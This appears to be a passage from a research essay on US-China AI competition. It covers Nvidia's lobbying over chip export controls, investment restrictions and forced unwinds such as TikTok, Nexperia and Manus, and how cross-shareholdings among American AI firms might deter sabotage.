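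China and America are unlikely to end their dependence on each other at the same time. If China can make enough advanced chips by 2030 while America still lacks magnets, America will be the dependent side, though China could be if its chipmaking stalls. The country that expects to stay dependent longer has a reason to restrict its own exports while its rival still needs them. The rival has a reason to keep the truce until its own new factories open, and much less reason afterwards.

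## Nvidia's campaign to keep selling chips to China

Nvidia is the AI industry's clearest test of whether exporters can restrain their own government, as commercial peace theory predicts. Customers based in China made up about a fifth of its revenue in its 2024 and 2025 financial years, and it has campaigned openly against American limits on what it can sell them. It won several concessions in 2025. But in November 2026 it said it had stopped shipping data-centre chips to China, even though it had American permission to sell some.

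### Why companies might restrain a government

The political scientist Etel Solingen divides the groups that support a government into two coalitions. The internationalist coalition includes exporters, banks and others who gain from open markets, and it wants stable relations abroad. The other coalition includes protected industries, the armed forces and their suppliers, and it has less to lose from conflict. Solingen argues that a state's behaviour towards its neighbours depends largely on which coalition its leaders rely on.

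Patrick McDonald argued in *The Invisible Hand of Peace* (2009) that private property matters to peace as well as free trade. A government that relies on taxes from private business needs some consent from the people who pay them, while one with its own sources of income can ignore them more easily.

Jonathan Kirshner's *Appeasing Bankers* (2007) found that financiers tend to oppose war because they fear debt, inflation and disorder, but they often fail to prevent it. Japanese financiers resisted military spending in the 1930s, and nationalists murdered several of the most prominent. Bankers in the City of London also opposed war in 1914 and failed to prevent it.

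### What Nvidia stood to lose

edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of a table from Nvidia's annual report, gives its revenue from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong:

| Financial year ending | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

The figures leave out most of the chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign-owned data centres in other countries.

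The most expensive restriction came on 9 April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion and took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and orders (Nvidia, 2025). The company reported spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and several times as much in 2025, still a tiny fraction of that charge.

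Nvidia told Washington that selling chips to China would make America stronger. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2025 that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy (Fortune, 2025). In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia argued that keeping it out of China had helped its competitors attract developers and customers, and that this helped them challenge it worldwide (Nvidia, 2026). A government can accept these arguments and remain just as hostile to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 sales in 2025 by saying that America wanted Chinese developers addicted to its technology.

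Nvidia also found other buyers. It announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Licensed sales of data-centre chips to China were $2.4 billion, or about 2 percent of the total. Gowa and Hicks found that losing trade does less harm to countries at war when there are other markets. Similarly, a company that can sell nearly everything it makes elsewhere has less reason to fight for one customer.

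### Wins, losses and their other causes

Nvidia's campaign coincided with several changes in American policy, but it was never the only pressure on the government:

| Date | American decision | Result for Nvidia | Other pressures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | Required licences for the A100 and H100 chips | Loss | Fear that China's armed forces would use them |
| October 2023 | Extended the controls to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China | Loss | Gaps in the 2022 rules |
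| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Loss | The tariff war and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer |
| May 2025 | Announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme | Win | A new president, and protests from allies and other companies |
| July and August 2025 | Promised and then granted H20 licences | Win | Talks over rare earths, and a promised share of the revenue |
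| December 2025 and January 2026 | Opened the way to licences for the more powerful H200 | Win | The trade truce, and progress by Huawei |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Loss | Pressure from Congress, and a scandal at Nvidia |

Nvidia's campaign to keep selling chips to China failed in 2022 and 2023, even though China was one of its largest markets. The campaign succeeded three times in the year after April 2025, when Nvidia's Chinese sales were falling. The size of its sales in China therefore does not explain when it succeeded.

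Access to the president doesn't fully explain it either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Donald Trump's Florida club in early April 2025. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20, but the government told Nvidia the same day that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China.

Huang met Trump again in July, and within days the government promised the licences. Lutnick said the licences were part of the trade deal on rare-earth magnets. If so, China's leverage largely explains the decision. But Nvidia may still have influenced it, because a concession to a rival is easier to make when a large American company also wants it.

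Later that year Trump considered discussing Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with Xi Jinping. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials talked him out of it. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, from the previous generation. The formal rule took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Nvidia wanted to sell both generations but got permission only for the older one, so its lobbying seems to have succeeded only within limits that security officials set.

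The government also wanted a share of the money. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of revenue from H20 sales to China, but by late October the company had made only about $50 million of licensed sales, according to a summary of Nvidia's accounts in Game Industry Library (2025). H200s bound for China pass through America for inspection and incur a 25 percent tariff. If that applied to the full price of all $2.4 billion of chips sold in the autumn quarter of 2026, the government collected $600 million. This income could give the Treasury its own reason to keep trade open, but even $600 million was less than a tenth of one percent of federal revenue for the quarter.

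Nvidia's record in Congress is also mixed. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers of advanced chips priority over Chinese ones. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final version. But in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which aimed to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through the cloud (vote count from Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*). Lawmakers were debating the next defence bill when Huang left Nvidia in November, according to The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026). In early December they were still considering stricter chip controls.

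### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by buying them through subsidiaries abroad or renting them from foreign data centres. The Trump administration's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was a win for Nvidia. Quartz (2026) reports that it also created doubt about whether the subsidiaries needed licences. Officials ended that doubt a year later by saying that the subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023.

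The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. A large training cluster has tens of thousands of chips.

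Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. But it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Nvidia had wanted.

Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst case, since the rule allows some rentals and officials may grant licences. If the estimate is right, the added delay of at least six months per model would be about as long as the setback from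 the attacks Delaney considered when estimating how likely China is to sabotage American AI.

Several pressures were behind the rule. The House vote shows that most lawmakers had wanted something like it for months. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule would help the department answer its critics. The timing may owe more to events at Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November after media reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The reports described the former executive as a suspected Chinese agent. The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) notes that the news agency could not confirm the reports of the relationship. The government released the rule three days after Huang resigned.

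The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, normally writes export controls and hears companies' complaints about them. A decision can therefore move to officials whom exporters find harder to reach, even in an open trade dispute.

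On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company also created a board committee on national security and export controls. A Chinese analyst quoted in Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (2026) thought this could lead Nvidia to restrict itself. Political pressure seems to have made the company more cautious, although companies with interests in a rival's market are supposed to restrain their government.

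### Companies that gain from tighter controls

American AI companies are divided over chip sales to China, although Solingen's theory assumes that a country's most international companies will be on the same side. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has campaigned for tighter chip controls since at least January 2025, and a year later he compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He cites national security, but Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, who would be weaker without the chips.

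Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act. It buys huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, and the act would have moved it ahead of Chinese customers in the queue. Defence contractors and companies that sell AI to the armed forces have a more general interest in rivalry, since fear of China helps justify their contracts. All these companies would lose less from sabotage than Nvidia would, and a delay to Chinese AI could help some of them, though that doesn't mean they would favour sabotage.

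Nvidia's interests are also divided. Its customers include governments that want their own AI, and companies buy more chips when they fear falling behind. An AI race could still be very profitable for Nvidia without trade between the United States and China.

### Opposite interests in China

Beijing did much to keep Nvidia out of the Chinese market. After America granted H20 licences in August 2025, Beijing restricted purchases, and Nvidia could not sell its H20 inventory. The same happened with most of the H200s that America licensed from February 2026. By July, shipments of data-centre chips to China accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, although they recovered briefly the following quarter.

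Chinese developers wanted Nvidia's chips enough to rent them abroad, but domestic chipmakers benefited when those developers could not buy them. Cambricon, a Huawei competitor, increased its revenue more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025. The Chinese government mostly favoured the chipmakers, because it wants China to need fewer American chips.

Some American lawmakers who supported tighter controls had proposed a bill requiring exported chips to report their location. Although Congress had not passed it, the bill prompted Chinese officials to question whether the H20 contained hidden weaknesses. Nvidia denied that it did, but the suspicion discouraged buyers and hurt the company's sales.

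China also weakened Nvidia, its best-placed advocate in Washington, by rejecting the company's chips. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1945 that a country can gain influence abroad by making foreign businesses depend on its market. Beijing seems to have valued independence from American suppliers more than that influence.

### Open lobbying and secret attacks

Nvidia's wins show that a company can help keep trade open when the president is willing to bargain and security officials do not object too strongly. A company has much less opportunity to prevent sabotage, because it cannot lobby against a plan it does not know about. The government published the remote-access rule and allowed 60 days for comments, whereas an American president approves a covert operation by intelligence agencies by signing a secret authorisation and informing a few members of Congress.

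In 2014, leaked documents showed that the National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment made by Cisco, an American company, on its way to foreign customers and secretly fitted it with surveillance devices. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to Barack Obama to complain that such practices would destroy trust in American technology. The operation was espionage, not sabotage, but it damaged Cisco, which could object only after the press had exposed it.

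A government might still refrain from sabotage if it expected its own companies to suffer when the attack was discovered. Officials would have to consider exporters when planning the attack and doubt that they could keep it secret. Nvidia's Chinese revenue would be a weak argument against an attack, since the US government has repeatedly and publicly cut off that revenue itself.

Nvidia opposes remote controls in its chips. It has warned that America might require mechanisms that could disable chips after unauthorised use, and in August 2025 it publicly rejected the idea of "kill switches". Such a switch could give America an easy way to shut down a Chinese data centre. A supplier with foreign customers thus has a commercial reason to keep this method of sabotage out of its products, and it can argue against such switches openly before anyone plans an attack.

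Nvidia has less interest in protecting the data centre itself. A shareholder loses money when a rival's project fails, but Nvidia has already been paid for the chips inside. It might even sell replacements, if the customer did not blame America and both governments allowed the sale.

If China attacked, American retaliation against its chip supply would hurt its AI developers most. But Beijing has already stopped them from buying many of the chips they wanted, so the threat of losing the rest might not deter it.

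## Laws that break up cross-border ownership of AI companies

A stake in a rival can prevent sabotage only if both governments let the investor buy and keep it, and America and China increasingly refuse. Both limit what foreigners may own within their borders. America also restricts what its citizens may buy in China, and China restricts the technology its companies may sell abroad.

### What Americans may not buy in China

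The American rule on outbound investment took effect on 2 January 2025. It applies to Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on AI, chips or quantum technology. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) bans some investments and requires investors to report others within 30 days of completing them:

| Field | Banned | Must be reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
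| AI | Systems intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (10²⁴ if it learned mainly from biological sequences) | Other systems trained with more than 10²³ operations, or intended for cybersecurity or controlling robots |
| Chips | Chip-design software, chipmaking machines, advanced chips and supercomputers | Other chips |
| Quantum | Quantum computers and their critical parts, and some sensors and networks | Nothing |

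The computing threshold for the ban was high. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so by that measure an American could have invested in DeepSeek and would only have had to notify the Treasury.

Under the rule, Americans may still buy publicly traded shares and index funds, put up to $2 million into a private fund, or honour commitments they made before 2025. The exceptions for shares and funds do not apply if the investor gets rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. An American company may also buy out all of a firm's Chinese owners if the firm then no longer counts as Chinese. The rule therefore allows some complete takeovers but bans the large shared holdings that cross-ownership would need.

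An investor who breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The dollar amount is the 2025 figure, which adjusts a base of $250,000 for inflation. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also force the investor to sell.

The rule originally rested on a presidential order, but on 18 December 2025 Congress gave it a basis in law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that the act will extend the programme to more technologies and other adversaries, including Russia and Iran, once the Treasury writes new rules.

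The Treasury proposed those rules on 22 October 2026. They would ban investment in Chinese developers of AI systems of any size, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says that officials dropped the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast to define advanced models by a single number. A company would also count as Chinese if a Chinese citizen or entity could direct its management, even if the company had moved abroad. The law requires final rules by 13 March 2027. Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that the proposal would still exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases.

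### Foreign owners in America

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment in US companies. It judges deals one at a time, and the president can block or undo them. A 2018 law extended its reviews to minority stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to unpublished technical information.

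The Chinese games company Kunlun bought 60 percent of the dating app Grindr in 2016 and the rest in 2018, for about $245 million in all. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States was concerned about Chinese access to users' data, and Kunlun agreed to sell. It received about $608 million in 2020. A forced sale can therefore end an ownership tie and still earn the owner a profit.

### China's limits on ownership and technology

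China closes some internet businesses, such as online news, to foreign investors and has long capped foreign ownership of many others at 50 percent. Companies such as Alibaba got around these limits with a structure called a variable interest entity. In this structure, foreigners buy shares in a company outside China that has a contractual right to the profits of a Chinese business it does not own.

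These contracts separate cash-flow rights from control rights, much as Bostrom proposes, but they protect investors poorly. In 2011 Yahoo, which owned about 43 percent of Alibaba, revealed that Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba, had moved its payments business, Alipay, into a company he controlled. Ma said that Chinese licensing rules required domestic ownership. Yahoo and the other main foreign shareholder, SoftBank, had to settle for compensation.

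China can also allow a company's shares to be sold while restricting the export of its technology. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

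A foreign investor who wanted only dividends could accept such controls. They would matter more to a company buying a Chinese developer for its models, since it might get the shares but not the models.

### TikTok

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is one of China's leading AI developers. It has said that international investors own about 60 percent of the company and that its founders and employees own the rest. The American trading firm Susquehanna reportedly holds about 15 percent.

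In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025 or see the app banned. The law treats a holding of 20 percent or more by owners from an adversary country as foreign control. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Trump returned to office on 20 January and repeatedly delayed enforcement while his officials negotiated a sale.

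The TikTok deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, each took 15 percent of a new joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The venture's mostly American board oversees user data, content moderation and the algorithm's security. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. It also kept the American advertising and e-commerce businesses.

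Vice President JD Vance had valued the American business at about $14 billion, which would make ByteDance's holding worth about $2.8 billion. Bloomberg reported before the deal closed that licence fees and dividends could give ByteDance around half of the profits. If so, ByteDance lost much of its control but kept a large part of the income. This arrangement resembles Bostrom's model, and the holding is just under the 20 percent limit he suggested for each country. The deal also suggests that American politicians can tolerate a Chinese claim on profits when Americans control the data.

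Susquehanna's role is a small test of Bostrom's expectation that wealthy shareholders would oppose hostile acts. Its co-founder, Jeff Yass, is a major Republican donor. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but he came out against a ban in March 2024, shortly after meeting Yass. He said they had not discussed the app. Congress passed the law in April. Investors may have helped soften the outcome, but they did not prevent the forced sale.

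### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought control of it in 2019 and the rest later. The United States blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, because he feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. On 7 October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in the company under an administrator, though Wingtech remained the economic owner.

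China had already banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. Carmakers soon ran short of chips. China exempted chips for civilian use in November, and Karremans suspended his order on the 19th. China's control of factories on its territory therefore gave it leverage over the Dutch government, but the court's measures stayed in place.

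The two halves of the company have since fought in the courts of both countries. In September 2026, China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) reported that a Chinese court had frozen 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch equipment maker. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia alleges they disrupted its business by setting up a competing supply chain in China. A Dutch court has also protected Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

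On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or pay up to €300 million. Wingtech rejects the ruling as baseless and says it has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). Court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Wingtech's shares fell more than 70 percent in the first ten and a half months of 2026 (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)).

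If Nexperia's allegation is true, the case counts against the deterrence argument, because a company should have the least reason to harm a business it wholly owns. But Wingtech had lost control of the Dutch business and might never regain it, so it had more to gain from the Chinese factories it could still run.

### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022. The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in spring 2025 that valued the company at about $500 million, so the investors in that round bought roughly 15 percent. Butterfly Effect then laid off staff in China and moved to Singapore. The US Treasury looked into Benchmark's investment, but Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify the review once Manus was Singaporean. The October 2026 proposal's wider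 test of Chinese control is probably meant to cover similar cases.

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion and said that no Chinese owners would remain. Beijing still considered the technology Chinese. In spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

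By June, before the companies had finished separating, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing links with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the takeover (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). The founders were back in charge by September, but it was still unclear who would own the shares. There was talk of the Chinese company Tencent becoming the largest shareholder (China Money Network, 2026, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*).

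| Company | Shares | Control | Technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok's American business | ByteDance went from full ownership to 19.9 percent | A mostly American board oversees data and security | ByteDance owns the algorithm and licenses it |
| Nexperia | Wingtech is still the economic owner, but an administrator holds nearly all the shares | Wingtech lost the Dutch business and kept its hold on the Chinese factories | The two halves are fighting over it in court |
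| Manus | Meta had to give up the whole company | The founders took it back | Meta lost access to systems and data, but not whatever its engineers had learned |

### American money in Chinese AI

American investors were once important to Chinese AI. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted 401 deals between 2015 and 2021 that included American investors. These deals raised $40.2 billion, 37 percent of all investment in Chinese AI companies, though some of that money came from non-American investors in the same deals.

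Much of the decline came before the rule. The data company PitchBook put American venture investment in all Chinese industries at $32.9 billion in 2021 and $9.7 billion in 2022. China's crackdown on its technology companies and its slowing economy had made Chinese companies less attractive to investors, who also expected restrictions.

There is less information on what happened after January 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the rule's first 21 months, or 57 a year. Weinstein and Luong's count also averages 57 deals a year, but the match does not show that investment held up, because notifications include chip companies and leave out banned deals and smaller AI systems. The total also does not show how much money was involved. Before the rule took effect, the Treasury expected it to cover 318 transactions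 a year, counting both banned and reportable ones.

The rule applies only to new investments, so older stakes remain. ByteDance's share buyback in August 2025 valued the company at about $330 billion, which would make Susquehanna's 15 percent stake worth about $50 billion, far more than Meta paid for Manus. America would put that stake at risk by sabotaging ByteDance, but the loss would fall on a private firm rather than on the officials who approved the attack.

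### Why governments distrust foreign owners

The U.S. and Chinese governments both have serious reasons for these laws. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* notes that, besides money, American investors bring management help, introductions to talented people, prestige and access to markets. All of these could help a rival develop military technology faster. China similarly worries about losing its engineers and their work to American buyers.

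Ownership can also make spying possible. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had improperly obtained journalists' TikTok data while looking for the source of leaks. Those employees were acting for the company. American officials never published proof that Beijing had used TikTok to spy on Americans, but the Supreme Court accepted the risk that it could as a sufficient reason for the law.

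An owner with inside access is also better placed to commit sabotage. Suppose an attack would cost a foreign state $2 billion to mount and, if it succeeded, would earn the state $20 billion and cost an American AI company $100 billion. An outsider with a 5 percent chance of success would expect to gain 0.05 × 20 = $1 billion, less than the cost of the attack, so it would not attack. If the state owned 15 percent of the company, it would bear that share of the loss, and success would be worth only 20 − 0.15 × 100 = $5 billion. But if it also had enough inside access to raise its chance of success to 50 percent, its expected gain would be 0.5 × 5 = $2.5 billion, more than the cost of the attack. With the same stake but no access, the expected gain would be $0.25 billion.

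In this example, a moderate stake with access is more dangerous than no stake. With a stake of 20 percent or more, the state would gain nothing even from a successful attack, so access would no longer matter. But few governments would let a rival buy that much of a leading AI company and place its people inside.

### What the restrictions cost

When America removes Chinese owners from an American company, it also removes a reason for China not to sabotage that company. The outbound rule makes China less safe, because it leaves Americans with less to lose from damage to Chinese projects, but American officials have little reason to object to that. China makes itself less safe in the same way when it blocks American buyers. Each government is therefore safer if its rival's investors own part of its companies, but it has little reason to let its own citizens buy into the rival's companies unless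 the rival does the same.

The stakes that these laws have broken up so far were small. ByteDance could have lost at most about $14 billion if TikTok's American business had failed, and Meta had about $2 billion in Manus. Neither loss would deter sabotage by a government that feared for its survival. The loss of investor confidence may matter more. After Manus and Nexperia, investors have good reason to expect that a government will undo a politically sensitive purchase, so they may keep their stakes small or stay away.

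### Whether passive shares would be acceptable

American policy already treats passive investors more leniently. In a memorandum of February 2025, Trump promised tighter limits on Chinese investment in American technology but said America would keep welcoming passive investment from all foreigners, meaning stakes without votes, board seats or access to unpublished technology. The outbound rule exempts publicly traded shares for similar reasons. Two leading Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gives American funds a legal way to own part of them.

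Passive shares would remove most of the concern about spying and inside sabotage, but not all of the concern about funding a rival, because a company can spend the money it raises from new shares on chips and engineers. Buying existing shares from another shareholder gives the company no money directly, so a government that wanted a stake in a rival could buy only existing shares.

An investor that gives up access to information cannot inspect a rival's unreleased systems to check whether it is secretly racing, so passive shares would do little to help companies slow down together. The investor would also find it harder to tell whether the rival was hiding profits or moving its best technology elsewhere, as Yahoo's experience with Alipay shows.

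The size of the stake is a harder problem. A government has little to lose when its country's holdings are spread among thousands of funds, but a single state-owned stake large enough to deter sabotage would alarm the host country even if it carried no voting rights. The TikTok law counts a 20 percent stake as foreign control whether or not the owner can see any data. Congress would probably have to adopt a different test before China could hold a passive stake of that size in a leading American AI company.

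## Shareholdings and shared compute among American AI companies

American companies can invest in one another far more freely than they can invest in Chinese ones, and several have bought large stakes in AI competitors. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon and Google together owned 28 percent of the company, although both sell their own AI models. Anthropic also rents data centres from SpaceX, whose AI business, xAI, makes the rival chatbot Grok. The companies made these deals to raise money and sell compute, but the deals also created financial ties that might discourage sabotage.

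### Who owns part of whom

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took the two companies' stakes from Anthropic's final prospectus and valued them at the offering price of $83 a share. The table adds the other main investments:

| Investor | Developer | Size and date | Investor's other dealings with the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27 percent, worth $135 billion, in October 2025 | Supplier, customer and competitor |
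| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6 percent, worth $161 billion, in November 2026 | Supplier, reseller and competitor |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4 percent, worth $147 billion, in November 2026 | Supplier, reseller and competitor |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Promised up to $5 billion in November 2025 and bought more shares a year later | Supplier, reseller and competitor |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Promised up to $10 billion in November 2025 and bought $10 billion of shares a year later | Supplier |
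| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 | Supplier |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026 | Supplier and competitor |
| Nvidia | xAI | Undisclosed amount in January 2026, a month before SpaceX bought xAI | Supplier |

Among these investors, Google is Anthropic's most direct rival because it sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses Anthropic wants as Claude customers. Nvidia has stakes in three competing developers, so it has little reason to care which of them wins.

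Under an October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic's business partners mostly own non-voting shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) explains that these become voting shares once the owner sells them. Amazon also holds convertible notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if converted.

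OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have disclosed no significant stakes in one another, so none of them would lose an investment by damaging another. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google. Anthropic does depend on Google's services to run its models, and has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on them by July 2033.

### What Google gains when Claude succeeds

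Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported a gain of $117 billion on its Anthropic shares. It has not sold them, so the gain is a rise in their estimated value.

If Claude wins new business that adds $10 billion to Anthropic's value, Google's 13.4 percent stake gains $1.34 billion. If all the new customers came from Gemini and Google's own business lost $10 billion of value, Google would be $8.66 billion worse off. But if only a tenth of the business came from Gemini, Google's own business would lose $1 billion and Google would come out $340 million ahead. Google would also earn more from renting compute to Anthropic and from the fee it keeps when customers buy Claude through its cloud service. Sales through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

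An attack that cut Anthropic's share price by 60 percent would cost Google about $88 billion. Unlike the bankers of 1914, Google's managers would both decide whether to attack and answer for the loss. A tie like this is therefore larger than most of those in the earlier cases and better placed to deter an attack.

### How a passive stake softens competition

The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop explained in 2000 that a company with even a passive stake in a competitor has less reason to take the competitor's customers, because it receives part of the profit those customers bring.

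Suppose Google could spend $900 million on lower prices and win customers who would bring it $1 billion of profit, all of which Anthropic would lose. Without any shares in Anthropic, Google would gain $100 million. With 13.4 percent of Anthropic, it would also lose $134 million on its shares, leaving it $34 million worse off, so it would not cut its prices and customers would pay more.

A controlling stake can do greater harm. Suppose Google could order Anthropic to raise its prices, and the increase would cost Anthropic $500 million in profit but send Google customers worth $200 million. A sole owner of both companies would refuse, because together they would lose $300 million. Google would bear only 13.4 percent of Anthropic's loss, or $67 million, and come out $133 million ahead. O'Brien and Salop concluded that control combined with a small share of the profits can reduce competition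 more than a full merger would. In this example, control also lets Google weaken Anthropic from inside, which is a form of sabotage.

A company that owns part of a rival loses some of the value of its stake when it harms that rival, whether through a cyberattack or a price cut. A stake large enough to discourage attacks will therefore also discourage some of the ordinary competition that benefits customers.

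Economists disagree about how strong this effect is. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) studied American airlines that had the same large investment funds among their shareholders, and estimated that this common ownership had raised fares by 3 to 7 percent. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) re-examined the industry and found no effect on fares.

Softer competition could help if it gave AI developers more time for safety, as in the race models where lower enmity makes the leader more careful. But investors may also push a developer to grow faster. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Such targets would reward Anthropic for selling more, however Google's stake in Anthropic affects Google's own prices.

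### The case for unwinding the stakes

In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received a share of the developers' revenue or profits, some rights to influence their decisions, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for other companies to obtain compute and engineers, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

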